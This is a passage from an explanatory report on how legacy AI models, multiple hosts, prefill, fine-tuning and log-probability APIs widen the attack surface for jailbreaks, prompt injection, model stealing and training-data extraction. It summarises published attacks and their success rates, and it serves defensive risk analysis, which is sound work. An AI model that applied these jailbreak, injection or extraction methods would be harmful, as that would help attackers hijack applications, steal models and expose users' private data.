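# How broad access, old model versions and compatibility modes widen the attack surface of deployed AI systems

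## What an attacker can reach in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the software people use to access it. Customers send requests over a network, and several programs handle each request before and after the model does. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it input or receive its output. A large AI provider has many such points because it sells several models, often in several versions, through its own service and other companies' clouds, with optional features that only some customers can use.

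Providers keep old models available and offer access through several companies for ordinary commercial reasons. A customer who has built software around one model does not want it to break when a new one comes out, and a customer who already pays one cloud company would rather not sign up with another. But attackers have the same options. Someone who fails against the newest model can try an older one, the same model through a different company, or a rarely used feature, and needs only one of these to work.

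### The path of one request

Suppose a shop runs a program that uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The program reaches the model through an API (application programming interface). *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) defines an API as a collection of commands or endpoints that two pieces of software use to communicate. An endpoint is one network address of the API, with its own rules for requests. A provider might have one endpoint for text and another for speech.

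Each request carries a key, a secret string that identifies the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a key on every request to its API and ties each key to one workspace within the customer's account. The key determines both who is billed and what the user can access, because providers sort accounts into access tiers, each with its own models, features and safeguards. Anyone who steals a key therefore gets that account's tier.

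The request arrives at a gateway, which, as Chandramouli and Butcher describe it, matches the request to its endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy (checking the key, limiting the number of requests) and passes the request to a running copy of the service behind it. One gateway often fronts many services, so an outsider who sees a single address may be able to reach a lot of software. An AI provider can add a router, which picks the model that will handle the request, and safety classifiers, programs that check the incoming text or the outgoing reply for forbidden content and can block it. The arrangement varies, and outsiders can see little of it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which serve other developers' models. None of the 16 disclosed in its API replies which route a request had taken.

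The next component is the language model, which reads and writes text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the serving software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. If the model is connected to tools, such as a search engine or a program that sends email, it can also write commands for them. The surrounding software runs each command and feeds the result back to the model, perhaps many times, before the finished reply goes to the shop's program.

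### Where the customer chooses

The model name in a request is either a snapshot identifier or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and its identifier always refers to that version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every identifier from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards refers to a single snapshot even though it contains no date, while some earlier models also have short aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot. Customers cannot tell from the name alone which kind they are using. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

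Customers can often choose the host as well. According to AWS's *Available models*, Amazon's cloud offers the same set of Claude models as Anthropic's own API, under identical names. But the system around a model can differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure cloud turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. They also found that hosts retire models at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Their evidence comes from public documents and ordinary API access, scored by one rater and audited by a co-author. It shows that the hosts differ, but not whether an attack works better on one than on another.

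The remaining choice is which features to use, and three are especially important to attackers. Prefill lets the client write the opening of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use it to force a format, for instance by supplying the first bracket of a data structure, but it also lets an outsider put words where the model's own would normally be. A fine-tuning API trains a provider's model further on a customer's data, giving the customer a version with altered weights. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. A probability of one half becomes about −0.69, and one in a hundred becomes about −4.6. Developers use log-probabilities as a rough measure of confidence, but they also give someone studying the model from outside much more information per request than the chosen words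 do.

### What an attacker may want

Many attackers want output that the provider's safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working malicious code or instructions for a weapon. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to produce such output. Someone using a jailbreak is usually the customer or a person who has the customer's key.

An attacker may instead aim to steal the model's weights, enough of its replies to train an imitation, or private text that it memorized in training. The attacker may also want the confidential instructions and documents that a business has supplied to its application.

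An attacker can also try to take control of an application that someone else has built on a model, and may not need an account with the model's provider to do so. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, in which they place instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The harm depends on which tools the application can use. An application that only summarises email might produce a false summary, whereas one that can also send email might forward the inbox to a stranger.

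How dangerous a feature is depends on what the attacker wants. Log-probabilities are most useful to someone trying to steal the model, tools to someone hijacking an application, and prefill to someone trying to get forbidden text.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produced the forbidden result. The rate depends on what the testers count as an attempt and on who judges the output. A low rate can also understate the risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of success, independent of the others, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

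### Three ways in which exposure grows

Computer scientists have formal measures of attack surface, but a simple list of what a provider has added or kept is enough to distinguish the ways the surface grows.

One source of attack surface is access breadth, meaning how many people the provider admits and how many features it lets them use. With OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, for example, each organisation that can create a fine-tuning job can alter a model's weights with data of its own choosing. In May 2026 OpenAI closed job creation to organisations that had never run fine-tuning, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will close job creation to the remaining active customers. Its notice gives no security reason, but each closure reduces the number of outsiders who can change a model.

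Exposure also grows with the number of versions kept in service. A legacy version is an older model or endpoint that remains in service after its successor has come out. OpenAI deprecates a model when it announces the model's shutdown, but the model keeps answering requests until then. Its August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o is deprecated but remains callable until January 14, 2027, although OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model in its place. After shutdown, or retirement, a model normally stops answering requests, but OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for continued access. Anthropic also tells customers that older models might still be available, and advises them to default to the latest.

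The third source is compatibility modes, which are endpoints, formats and settings that a provider keeps so that software written for another or older interface still works. OpenAI's older endpoint for translating speech will accept requests until February 26, 2027, although a newer endpoint does the same job, and Google runs a Gemini endpoint that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface. An old interface does not always lead to an old model. DeepSeek, for example, kept the same model name while switching it to successively newer models. An attacker looks for differences in how a compatibility mode handles requests, such as a setting that the main endpoint rejects but the compatible one still applies.

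### Where the worry comes from

Web engineers faced this problem long before companies sold access to language models. The protocols SSL and its successor TLS encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. By 2014 SSL 3.0 was obsolete and three versions of TLS had followed it, but much software still supported it so that old machines could connect. That support made possible a downgrade attack, which makes a system use an older or weaker option than its best one.

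*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) describes POODLE, an attack worked out at Google. Browsers and servers normally negotiate the newest protocol version that both support, and the protocol protects that negotiation against tampering. But some old servers handled the negotiation badly, so browsers retried failed connections with an older version. A browser could not tell whether an old server or an attacker had caused the failure. Someone in control of the network could therefore block each attempt until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0.

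Once the connection was using SSL 3.0, the attacker exploited the protocol's failure to fully check padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed block length. The attacker needed to make the browser send requests and to alter them on the way. On average, the server accepted one altered request in 256, and each acceptance revealed one byte of the cookie that kept the user logged in. A 16-byte secret would take around 4,100 requests, which a script can send without the user noticing.

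The POODLE attack worked even when the browser and the server both supported modern TLS. According to Virus Bulletin's *POODLE attack forces the Internet to move away from SSL 3.0* (2014), the weakness lay in the protocol, not in any one company's implementation. Möller and colleagues saw no reasonable workaround within SSL 3.0 and recommended disabling it. Because this might not be practical right away for those who had to deal with legacy systems, they also recommended a signal that marks a browser's retry as a fallback, so that a server that supports a newer version rejects the connection. The signal protects a connection only if both the browser and the server have installed it.

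Two years later the DROWN attack showed that an old option can harm people who never use it. A server that still supported SSL 2.0 put its modern connections at risk if it used the same key for both.

Attackers can also exploit forgotten interfaces. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "improper inventory management" in its 2023 list for APIs, as API9:2023. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* gives the example of attackers who steal data through an older, unpatched version of an API that is still connected to a database. The causes it lists include outdated documentation, endpoints with weak security requirements and access through third parties. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* emphasises the missing inventory, because an organisation that does not record which hosts and versions it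 runs may leave deprecated ones vulnerable. The suggested remedies are keeping an inventory, sending every API through a gateway, setting rules for retirement and auditing third parties periodically. Both sources are short practitioners' summaries, and neither gives figures for how often such breaches happen.

### How far the comparison carries

Much of this applies to AI models. Providers keep old options so that existing software still works, as browser makers did with SSL 3.0, but the safeguards on the newest option don't protect requests that go to another. As with SSL 3.0, shutting down an old version breaks whatever still depends on it.

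An old model is harder to repair than an old API. When an API contains an ordinary programming error, an engineer can correct the code in place, and most customers will never notice. A model has no faulty line to correct because its behaviour comes from its weights. Further training to fix one behaviour also changes others, and it produces a different model. Anthropic undertakes not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier, and releases any revised model under a new one. Customers value a snapshot because it stays the same, but this means its weaknesses stay too. The provider can still change the components around the model, and Anthropic lists safety classifiers among those that may change while the weights stay fixed. However, a request that gets past a new filter reaches the same model as before. In this respect, an old model is more like SSL 3.0, whose flaw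 lay in its design, than an unpatched server.

The attacker's position also differs. A POODLE attacker had to sit between two honest parties and force them down to the weaker version, and the fallback signal works because the browser is honest. A customer who wants an older model names it in the request. This involves no forced downgrade for a signal to detect, so the provider has to decide who may call the old model, what filters to put around it and whether to keep it running. The closer parallel to POODLE is an application whose router sends some requests to a weaker model, where an outsider may be able to influence the choice.

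Versions of SSL and TLS could be roughly ranked from least to most secure, but AI models can't be ranked this way. A newer model is usually more capable, so jailbreaking it may yield more dangerous help than jailbreaking its predecessor, even if the predecessor is easier to jailbreak. Someone who wants help with a difficult cyberattack may gain little from a compliant 2024 model. But that model's limited knowledge hardly hinders someone trying to hijack an email assistant, because the model only has to follow the injected instruction and have access to the inbox.

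## Theory: how an added route changes the risk

A provider deciding whether to keep an old model in service needs to know how much risk the model adds. Security researchers studied a similar question before language models existed. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting their "attack opportunities" instead of their bugs. They applied the idea to seven versions of Windows, and later work turned it into a formal metric.

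### The attack surface metric

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) starts from the parts of a program that exchange data with the outside. An entry point is a method (a callable piece of the program) that receives data from outside, and an exit point is a method that sends data out. A channel is a means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket. An untrusted data item is stored data, such as a file or cookie, that the program reads or writes and an outsider can also reach. The attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, in which M contains all the entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data.

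Manadhata and colleagues say that just counting these resources is misleading, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. They give each resource a ratio of damage potential to effort. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the method gains them. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type. Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use the resource. For example, a method that runs with administrator privileges (damage 5) and that anyone can call (effort 1) would contribute 5, while a method with ordinary privileges (damage 3) that only administrators can call (effort 5) would contribute 0.6. They add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data, which gives three totals.

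The totals are only meaningful for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two rival email servers. They don't measure code quality. A program with a large attack surface may have few bugs, but an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit them and do more damage. The metric also leaves out side channels, through which a system leaks information without sending it as data. A smaller attack surface doesn't always mean better security. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface. An AI provider could likewise reduce its measured surface by removing a safety classifier, because the classifier is also a program that handles text from outside.

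### What carries over to a language model

Most of the definitions fit a deployed model. API endpoints are entry points, and replies leave through exit points. A web page or email that an application passes to the model is an untrusted data item, and prompt injection is an attack through that item. Damage potential depends on the information the model can provide and the tools it can use, while effort depends partly on which access tier the attacker needs. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) adapts the metric to an AI agent, a model that acts through tools. For each exposed interface, it multiplies the measured probability of a successful attack by the impact, the privileges gained and how long the weakness stays exploitable, then adds the results.

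The probability term fills a gap in the 2007 metric, which counts only access rights as effort. With a language model, getting access can be as easy as opening an account, and the attacker's effort goes into finding text that produces the forbidden result. One text box accepts more possible inputs than anyone can check in advance, but the metric would count it as one entry point however many successful attacks exist.

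*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents across 44 scenarios. The organisers built a test set from successful attacks and ran it against 19 models. With one query per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models came close to 100%, even though the number of entry points was the same. All of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so a beginner would succeed less often.

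### One attacker and several routes

A simple probability model shows what another route adds. Suppose an attempt through route i succeeds with probability p_i. An attacker who has one attempt and knows the probabilities will choose the route with the largest p_i. An attacker who tries every route once succeeds with probability

1 − Π(1 − p_i),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the routes together. The product is the chance that every attempt fails. This formula assumes that the routes are independent, so that failing on one says nothing about the others.

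A hypothetical provider has three routes, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 on its newest model, 0.05 on an older one and 0.20 on an old model behind a compatibility mode. An attacker who tries each route once fails on all three with probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.7524, and so succeeds 24.8% of the time. The table shows how closing routes changes the risk from this attacker and from one who makes ten independent attempts on each open route.

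| Routes left open | One attempt on each | Ten attempts on each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 24.8% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 and 0.20 | 20.8% | 90.3% |
| 0.01 and 0.05 | 5.95% | 45.9% |
| 0.01 only | 1.0% | 9.6% |

Closing the weakest route reduces the risk far more than closing the middle one. It also helps more than strengthening the newest model, because even if that model were unbreakable, the other two routes would still give the attacker a 24% chance of success. The weakest route is not always the oldest, though. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a persuasion attack with a single try succeeded 7.63% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.42% against its predecessor, Fable 5.

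An attacker who knows which route is weakest, and can retry there freely, gains little from the others. Ten independent attempts on the 0.20 route alone give an 89.3% chance of at least one success. Extra routes help more when the attacker doesn't know which is weakest, has an account blocked on one of them, or keeps failing on one for the same reason.

### When versions share weaknesses

The independence assumption also appears in the theory of layered defences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, so both fail together one time in a hundred. If the safeguards share a weakness, they fail together more often and give less protection. Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on routes, because the attacker needs only one route to fail. Routes that share a weakness tend to fail together, so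 an extra route helps the attacker less than the formula suggests.

In the example above, the overlap between the routes' weaknesses has little effect. An attacker who tries all three routes succeeds 20% of the time if every attack that works on the two stronger routes also works on the weakest, the same as on the weakest alone, and 26% of the time if no attack works on more than one route. Overlap can make a large difference when the routes are about equally strong. If ten versions are each vulnerable to 5% of attacks, trying the same attack on all of them succeeds 40% of the time if their weaknesses are independent and 5% of the time if they are identical.

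Software engineers have long known that separately built programs tend to share faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the task. The paper also describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.

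In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models share weaknesses. They started with 75 small base models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models for each collection differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Every model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, they compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

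Two safety-trained copies of one base model failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same text, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models pretrained on different text. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the training text.

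By this evidence, two snapshots made from one base model probably share most of their weaknesses, so offering both adds little for an attacker who tries each in turn. A successor with a new base model adds more, but the overlap is still large. The prompts that most often broke one model broke another trained on the same text only about 7% less often. But the models tested were small, with at most a billion weights, and each pair had the same safety training. A commercial successor usually has new safety training too, which could make its weaknesses differ more from those of the older version.

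### Weighting by harm

Breaking an older, less capable model often gives an attacker less than breaking a newer one, but so far every success has counted the same. A provider can account for the difference by multiplying each route's probability of success by the harm a success would do.

Suppose 20% of attacks on an old model succeed, and each success causes 0.3 units of harm, in arbitrary units. Only 1% of attacks on the new model succeed, but each success causes 10 units. The expected harm per attack is 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the old model and 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 for the new one, so the new model accounts for more of the risk even though attacks on it succeed one-twentieth as often. If an attacker tries each model once, closing the old route removes half the routes but only 0.06 of the 0.16 units of expected harm. A provider that judged its exposure by the number of open routes would overestimate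 how much this reduces its risk.

Retries raise the new model's expected harm further above the old model's. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 89.3% on the old model and 9.6% on the new one. If only the first success does harm, the expected harm is 0.27 for the old model and 0.96 for the new. Retries add proportionally less on the old model because a single attempt was already more likely to succeed there.

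The harm figures depend on the attacker's goal as well as the model. An old model may work as well as a new one for hijacking an email assistant, so the harm might be 0.3 on both routes. The old route then scores 0.06 and the new one 0.003, so the old route is clearly the one to close. A provider therefore needs separate estimates for different kinds of misuse. The harm estimates are also much less certain than the success rates. In the first comparison, raising the old model's harm from 0.3 to 0.5 would have made the two routes equal.

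OpenAI made a judgement of this kind before it released two models with public weights. It assumed that attackers would get past the safeguards and asked how much they would gain. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" capability level. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the altered model on most of the biology tests.

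### An old version as a practice target

An old version can also help someone attack its successor. The attacker develops an attack on the old model, where failures have few consequences, and then uses it on the new one. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the attacker can practise on a private computer, where the provider can't see the attempts and has no account to block.

Suppose practice on the old model raises an attacker's probability of success against the new one from 0.01 to 0.03. The expected harm from attacks on the new model then rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Keeping the old model therefore adds 0.20 through practice, on top of the 0.06 from direct attacks on it. How much practice actually helps depends on transfer, meaning how often an attack that works on one model also works on another.

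In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) measured how well attacks transfer across four generations of Google's open Gemma models. A search program evolved attacks against each generation, keeping the best one for each combination of tactic, text encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per generation, then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three generations. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

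In each collection, between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks succeeded on the model generation they were developed against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded on other generations. Attacks developed against Gemma 3, the easiest generation to break, succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Mitra also sent each generation 400 plain harmful requests that had not been refined by search, and 4.6% of them succeeded on Gemma 4. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of requests, but it gives no sign that developing attacks against Gemma 3 made them more effective on Gemma 4.

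The replayed attacks avoided a refusal far more often than they produced anything harmful. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, 44% to 52% of them got some kind of answer. This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues, who counted non-refusals, found so much overlap between models. Mitra's harm figures are also uncertain, because a larger judge model confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies that the first judge had labeled harmful. The generations differed in size as well as age, from 7 to 31 billion weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

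Other studies found much more transfer. In *Fun-tuning* (2025), prompt injections computed against Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 50% to 60% of the time on the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used a smaller Gemma 3 model to learn which jailbreaks to use against a larger one. This succeeded 87% of the time, two percentage points below learning on the larger model directly. But the two models are different sizes of the same generation, and the attacker reused a choice of technique rather than a fixed set of prompts. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but this was an informal observation with no measured rate. Replaying finished attacks, as Mitra did, may therefore underestimate what an attacker who adapts them can achieve.

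Attacks also tend to transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two more. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared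 with 39.1% for those that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1.

An old model that is easy to break is therefore poor practice for attacking a stronger successor, but an attack that beats the successor will probably also work on applications still running the old model. In Dziemian and colleagues' replay, for example, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That gap probably overstates the improvement, because the test set included attacks chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the competition.

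Retiring an old model from an API removes only one of the models on which attackers can develop jailbreaks. If its weights are public, copies remain in circulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no way to recall them all. Attackers can also train a substitute. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. They made one model more like another by training it on the other's replies to harmless requests, and attacks developed on the imitation then transferred better to the original. Because the requests are harmless, a provider's filters have no forbidden content to block.

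## Experiments on fine-tuning and log-probabilities

An outsider with a plain text interface can only send and receive text. An API that returns log-probabilities also reveals some of the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs, and a fine-tuning API lets the outsider change the model. Researchers have attacked both features, sometimes on live commercial services. Providers have since restricted much of what those attacks relied on, so some of the best-known ones no longer work as published.

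### How token scores reveal a model's size

Just before it produces a token, a language model has a list of d numbers that sums up its processing of the text so far. This list is the hidden vector, and d is the model's hidden size. The model multiplies the vector by its final layer, a V×d matrix of weights, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With h for the hidden vector and W for the matrix, the result is

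z = Wh,

which contains one score for each token. V is much larger than d. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192.

Because all V scores come from only d numbers, they can't vary freely. For example, a toy model with three tokens and a hidden size of 2 might have a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The hidden vector (3, 1) then gives the scores 3, 1 and 7, and the hidden vector (1, 2) gives 1, 2 and 4. The third score is always the second plus twice the first. Someone who saw enough of these lists could work out that each one is computed from only two numbers.

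With a real model, the attacker collects score lists for many prompts and stacks them into a matrix. The rank of that matrix is the largest number of lists that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. It rises with each new list until it reaches d, then stays there. Rounding errors make the computed rank unreliable, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction.

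In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first estimated the hidden sizes of six open models, for which the true values were public. Five estimates were within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 and traced the difference to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

Commercial APIs did not return full score lists. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the few likeliest tokens. A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant:

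log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The constant is the same for every token at that step, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. To get log-probabilities for tokens that were not among the most likely, the team used logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's score and that developers use to steer or restrict a model's output. The team pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the bias. Recovering a whole list of scores this way took one query for every four tokens.

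### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available through its API on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
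| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team copied the final layer of only ada and babbage, then deleted the data. Each copy was nearly exact, apart from a d×d matrix that the attack cannot determine.

Keeping the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures private achieved little, because another group had independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated that model's hidden size at about 4,096, using queries that cost under $1,000. They also noted that honest customers can use a model's outputs as a kind of signature to check which model is answering and to detect some kinds of update.

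The stolen layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They expected no immediate practical consequences. The hidden size gives a competitor a hint about the total number of weights, and the layer might help with other attacks, but the layer alone is not enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. The team says the changes prevented the attack or made it more expensive, but does not list them. Its proposals included removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker with only logit bias can still find each score by adjusting the bias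 until the chosen token changes. The team's best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the attack with both features.

Two years later, the major APIs differed widely in how many probabilities they returned. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as returning none, Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models as returning the top 5, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as returning the top 20. OpenAI's older model therefore exposed more than its successor. An attacker who needs probabilities has a reason to request an old version by name even if its refusals are no weaker.

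### Recovering hidden prompts

A business often gives its application confidential instructions, which the model processes before each customer's message. These instructions affect the probability of every possible token at each point in the reply, including tokens that don't appear in it, so log-probabilities contain more information about the instructions than the text does.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a small model to recover the prompt from log-probabilities. Earlier methods of this type used only the probabilities for the first token of the reply, because a full list for every token was too large to handle. Nazir and colleagues used the rank argument to shrink each list from V numbers to about d without losing information. They could then use the lists for many tokens, which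 helps because some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply.

The system was trained on two million instructions and tested on others it had not seen. Against Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of the prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method using log-probabilities and 21% for a method that used only the text of replies. On a separate set of programming requests, it recovered 60% and the text-only method 17%. Against the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered only 33% of the first set, 22% of the programming requests and 5% of a third set, of conversational messages.

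All of these tests used models with seven or eight billion weights, running on the researchers' own machines. An attack on a live API would be slower. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker would need more than 4,000 log-probabilities for every token of the reply, and each would take several queries if the API returns only the most likely token's log-probability. The attacker would also need log-probabilities for replies generated under the hidden prompt, so this method would not work against an application that passes on only the text.

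### Extracting training data

Models memorize some of the text they were trained on, and an attacker can try to extract it by supplying the beginning of a passage and asking for more. Liu and colleagues measured how the risk depends on m, the number of token probabilities the API returns. They express the risk as b, where an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to extract any protected passage of a given length. That is about a thousand queries at b = 10 and about four billion at b = 32.

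The estimate uses the rank of each correct token, its place when the model's candidates are sorted from most to least probable. An attacker who can adjust how the API samples tokens can restrict the choice to the top r candidates and make them almost equally likely. The model then produces a correct token of rank r with probability at most about 1/r. For a passage of three tokens with ranks 1, 2 and 4, the chance of getting all three is 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the attacker needs about eight tries.

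Liu and colleagues apply the 1/r figure to tokens that rank within the top m, and the model's own lower probability to the rest. The estimated risk therefore rises as the API returns more probabilities, and they recommend a low cap on m as a defence. But the cap doesn't protect the passages that a model has memorized best. If every token in a passage has rank 1, a model set to choose the most likely token each time will produce the passage in one try, so the attacker needs no probabilities.

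Training can protect more of those passages. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B and a collection of books, 20% of passages were extractable at b = 32. The share fell to 0.4% for a version trained further to follow instructions and avoid reciting text. These are worst-case figures because the calculation assumes an attacker who already has the full passage and knows the best settings for each token, which no real attacker does. The team ran it on open models, not live APIs.

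### Using numbers to guide an attack

Log-probabilities can also help someone write a jailbreak or a prompt injection. An attacker who gets only text learns whether an attempt worked, but can't tell which of a hundred failed variations came closest. If the API also reveals the probability of the reply the attacker wants, the attacker might see one variation raise it from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model still refuses, but the attacker knows to keep that variation and build on it. A program can repeat this thousands of times, changing a few tokens at each step.

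According to *Fun-tuning*, providers responded to attacks of this kind by returning few log-probabilities or none. Its experiments showed that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini gave out much the same information by another route. During training, the service reported a loss for each step, which measures how improbable the model finds the answer in the training example. For an answer y to a prompt x, the usual loss is

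−log P(y | x),

so a low loss means that the model was already likely to give that answer. Ordinary customers watch the loss to see whether training is working. The attackers submitted candidate injections as training examples, with the reply they wanted as the answer, and set the learning rate so low that training hardly changed the model. The reported losses then ranked the candidates. The service shuffled the examples, but the team found a way to match most losses to their inputs.

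The tests used 40 prompt injections from a public collection by Meta. For each one, the program searched for 40 extra tokens to place around the injected instruction, and GPT-4o judged whether the target model had followed it. To measure how much the losses contributed, the team repeated the search with random numbers in their place.

| Target | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
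|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

A little over half of the improvement came from the losses. The rest came from trying many variations and keeping the best for each injection, which needs no access to fine-tuning. When the team replayed the attacks developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage of the losses nearly disappeared. Attacks developed using the losses succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% for those developed using random numbers.

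All the experiments cost less than $10 because fine-tuning Gemini was free at the time. However, a single injection took about 15 hours of fine-tuning jobs on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Injections that tried to send a user to a fake password page succeeded in only about 10% to 20% of cases.

The team told Google about the attack in November 2024. In April 2025 Google set a minimum learning rate and a minimum batch of four examples, so that attackers could no longer match a loss to a single input. OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the team had reported anything to it, for unknown reasons. The team could not recheck the settings on Vertex AI, Google's separate platform for businesses, where the minimum had been as low as on the service they attacked. These limits also affect ordinary customers, since a low learning rate can make training more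 stable.

### Training away refusals

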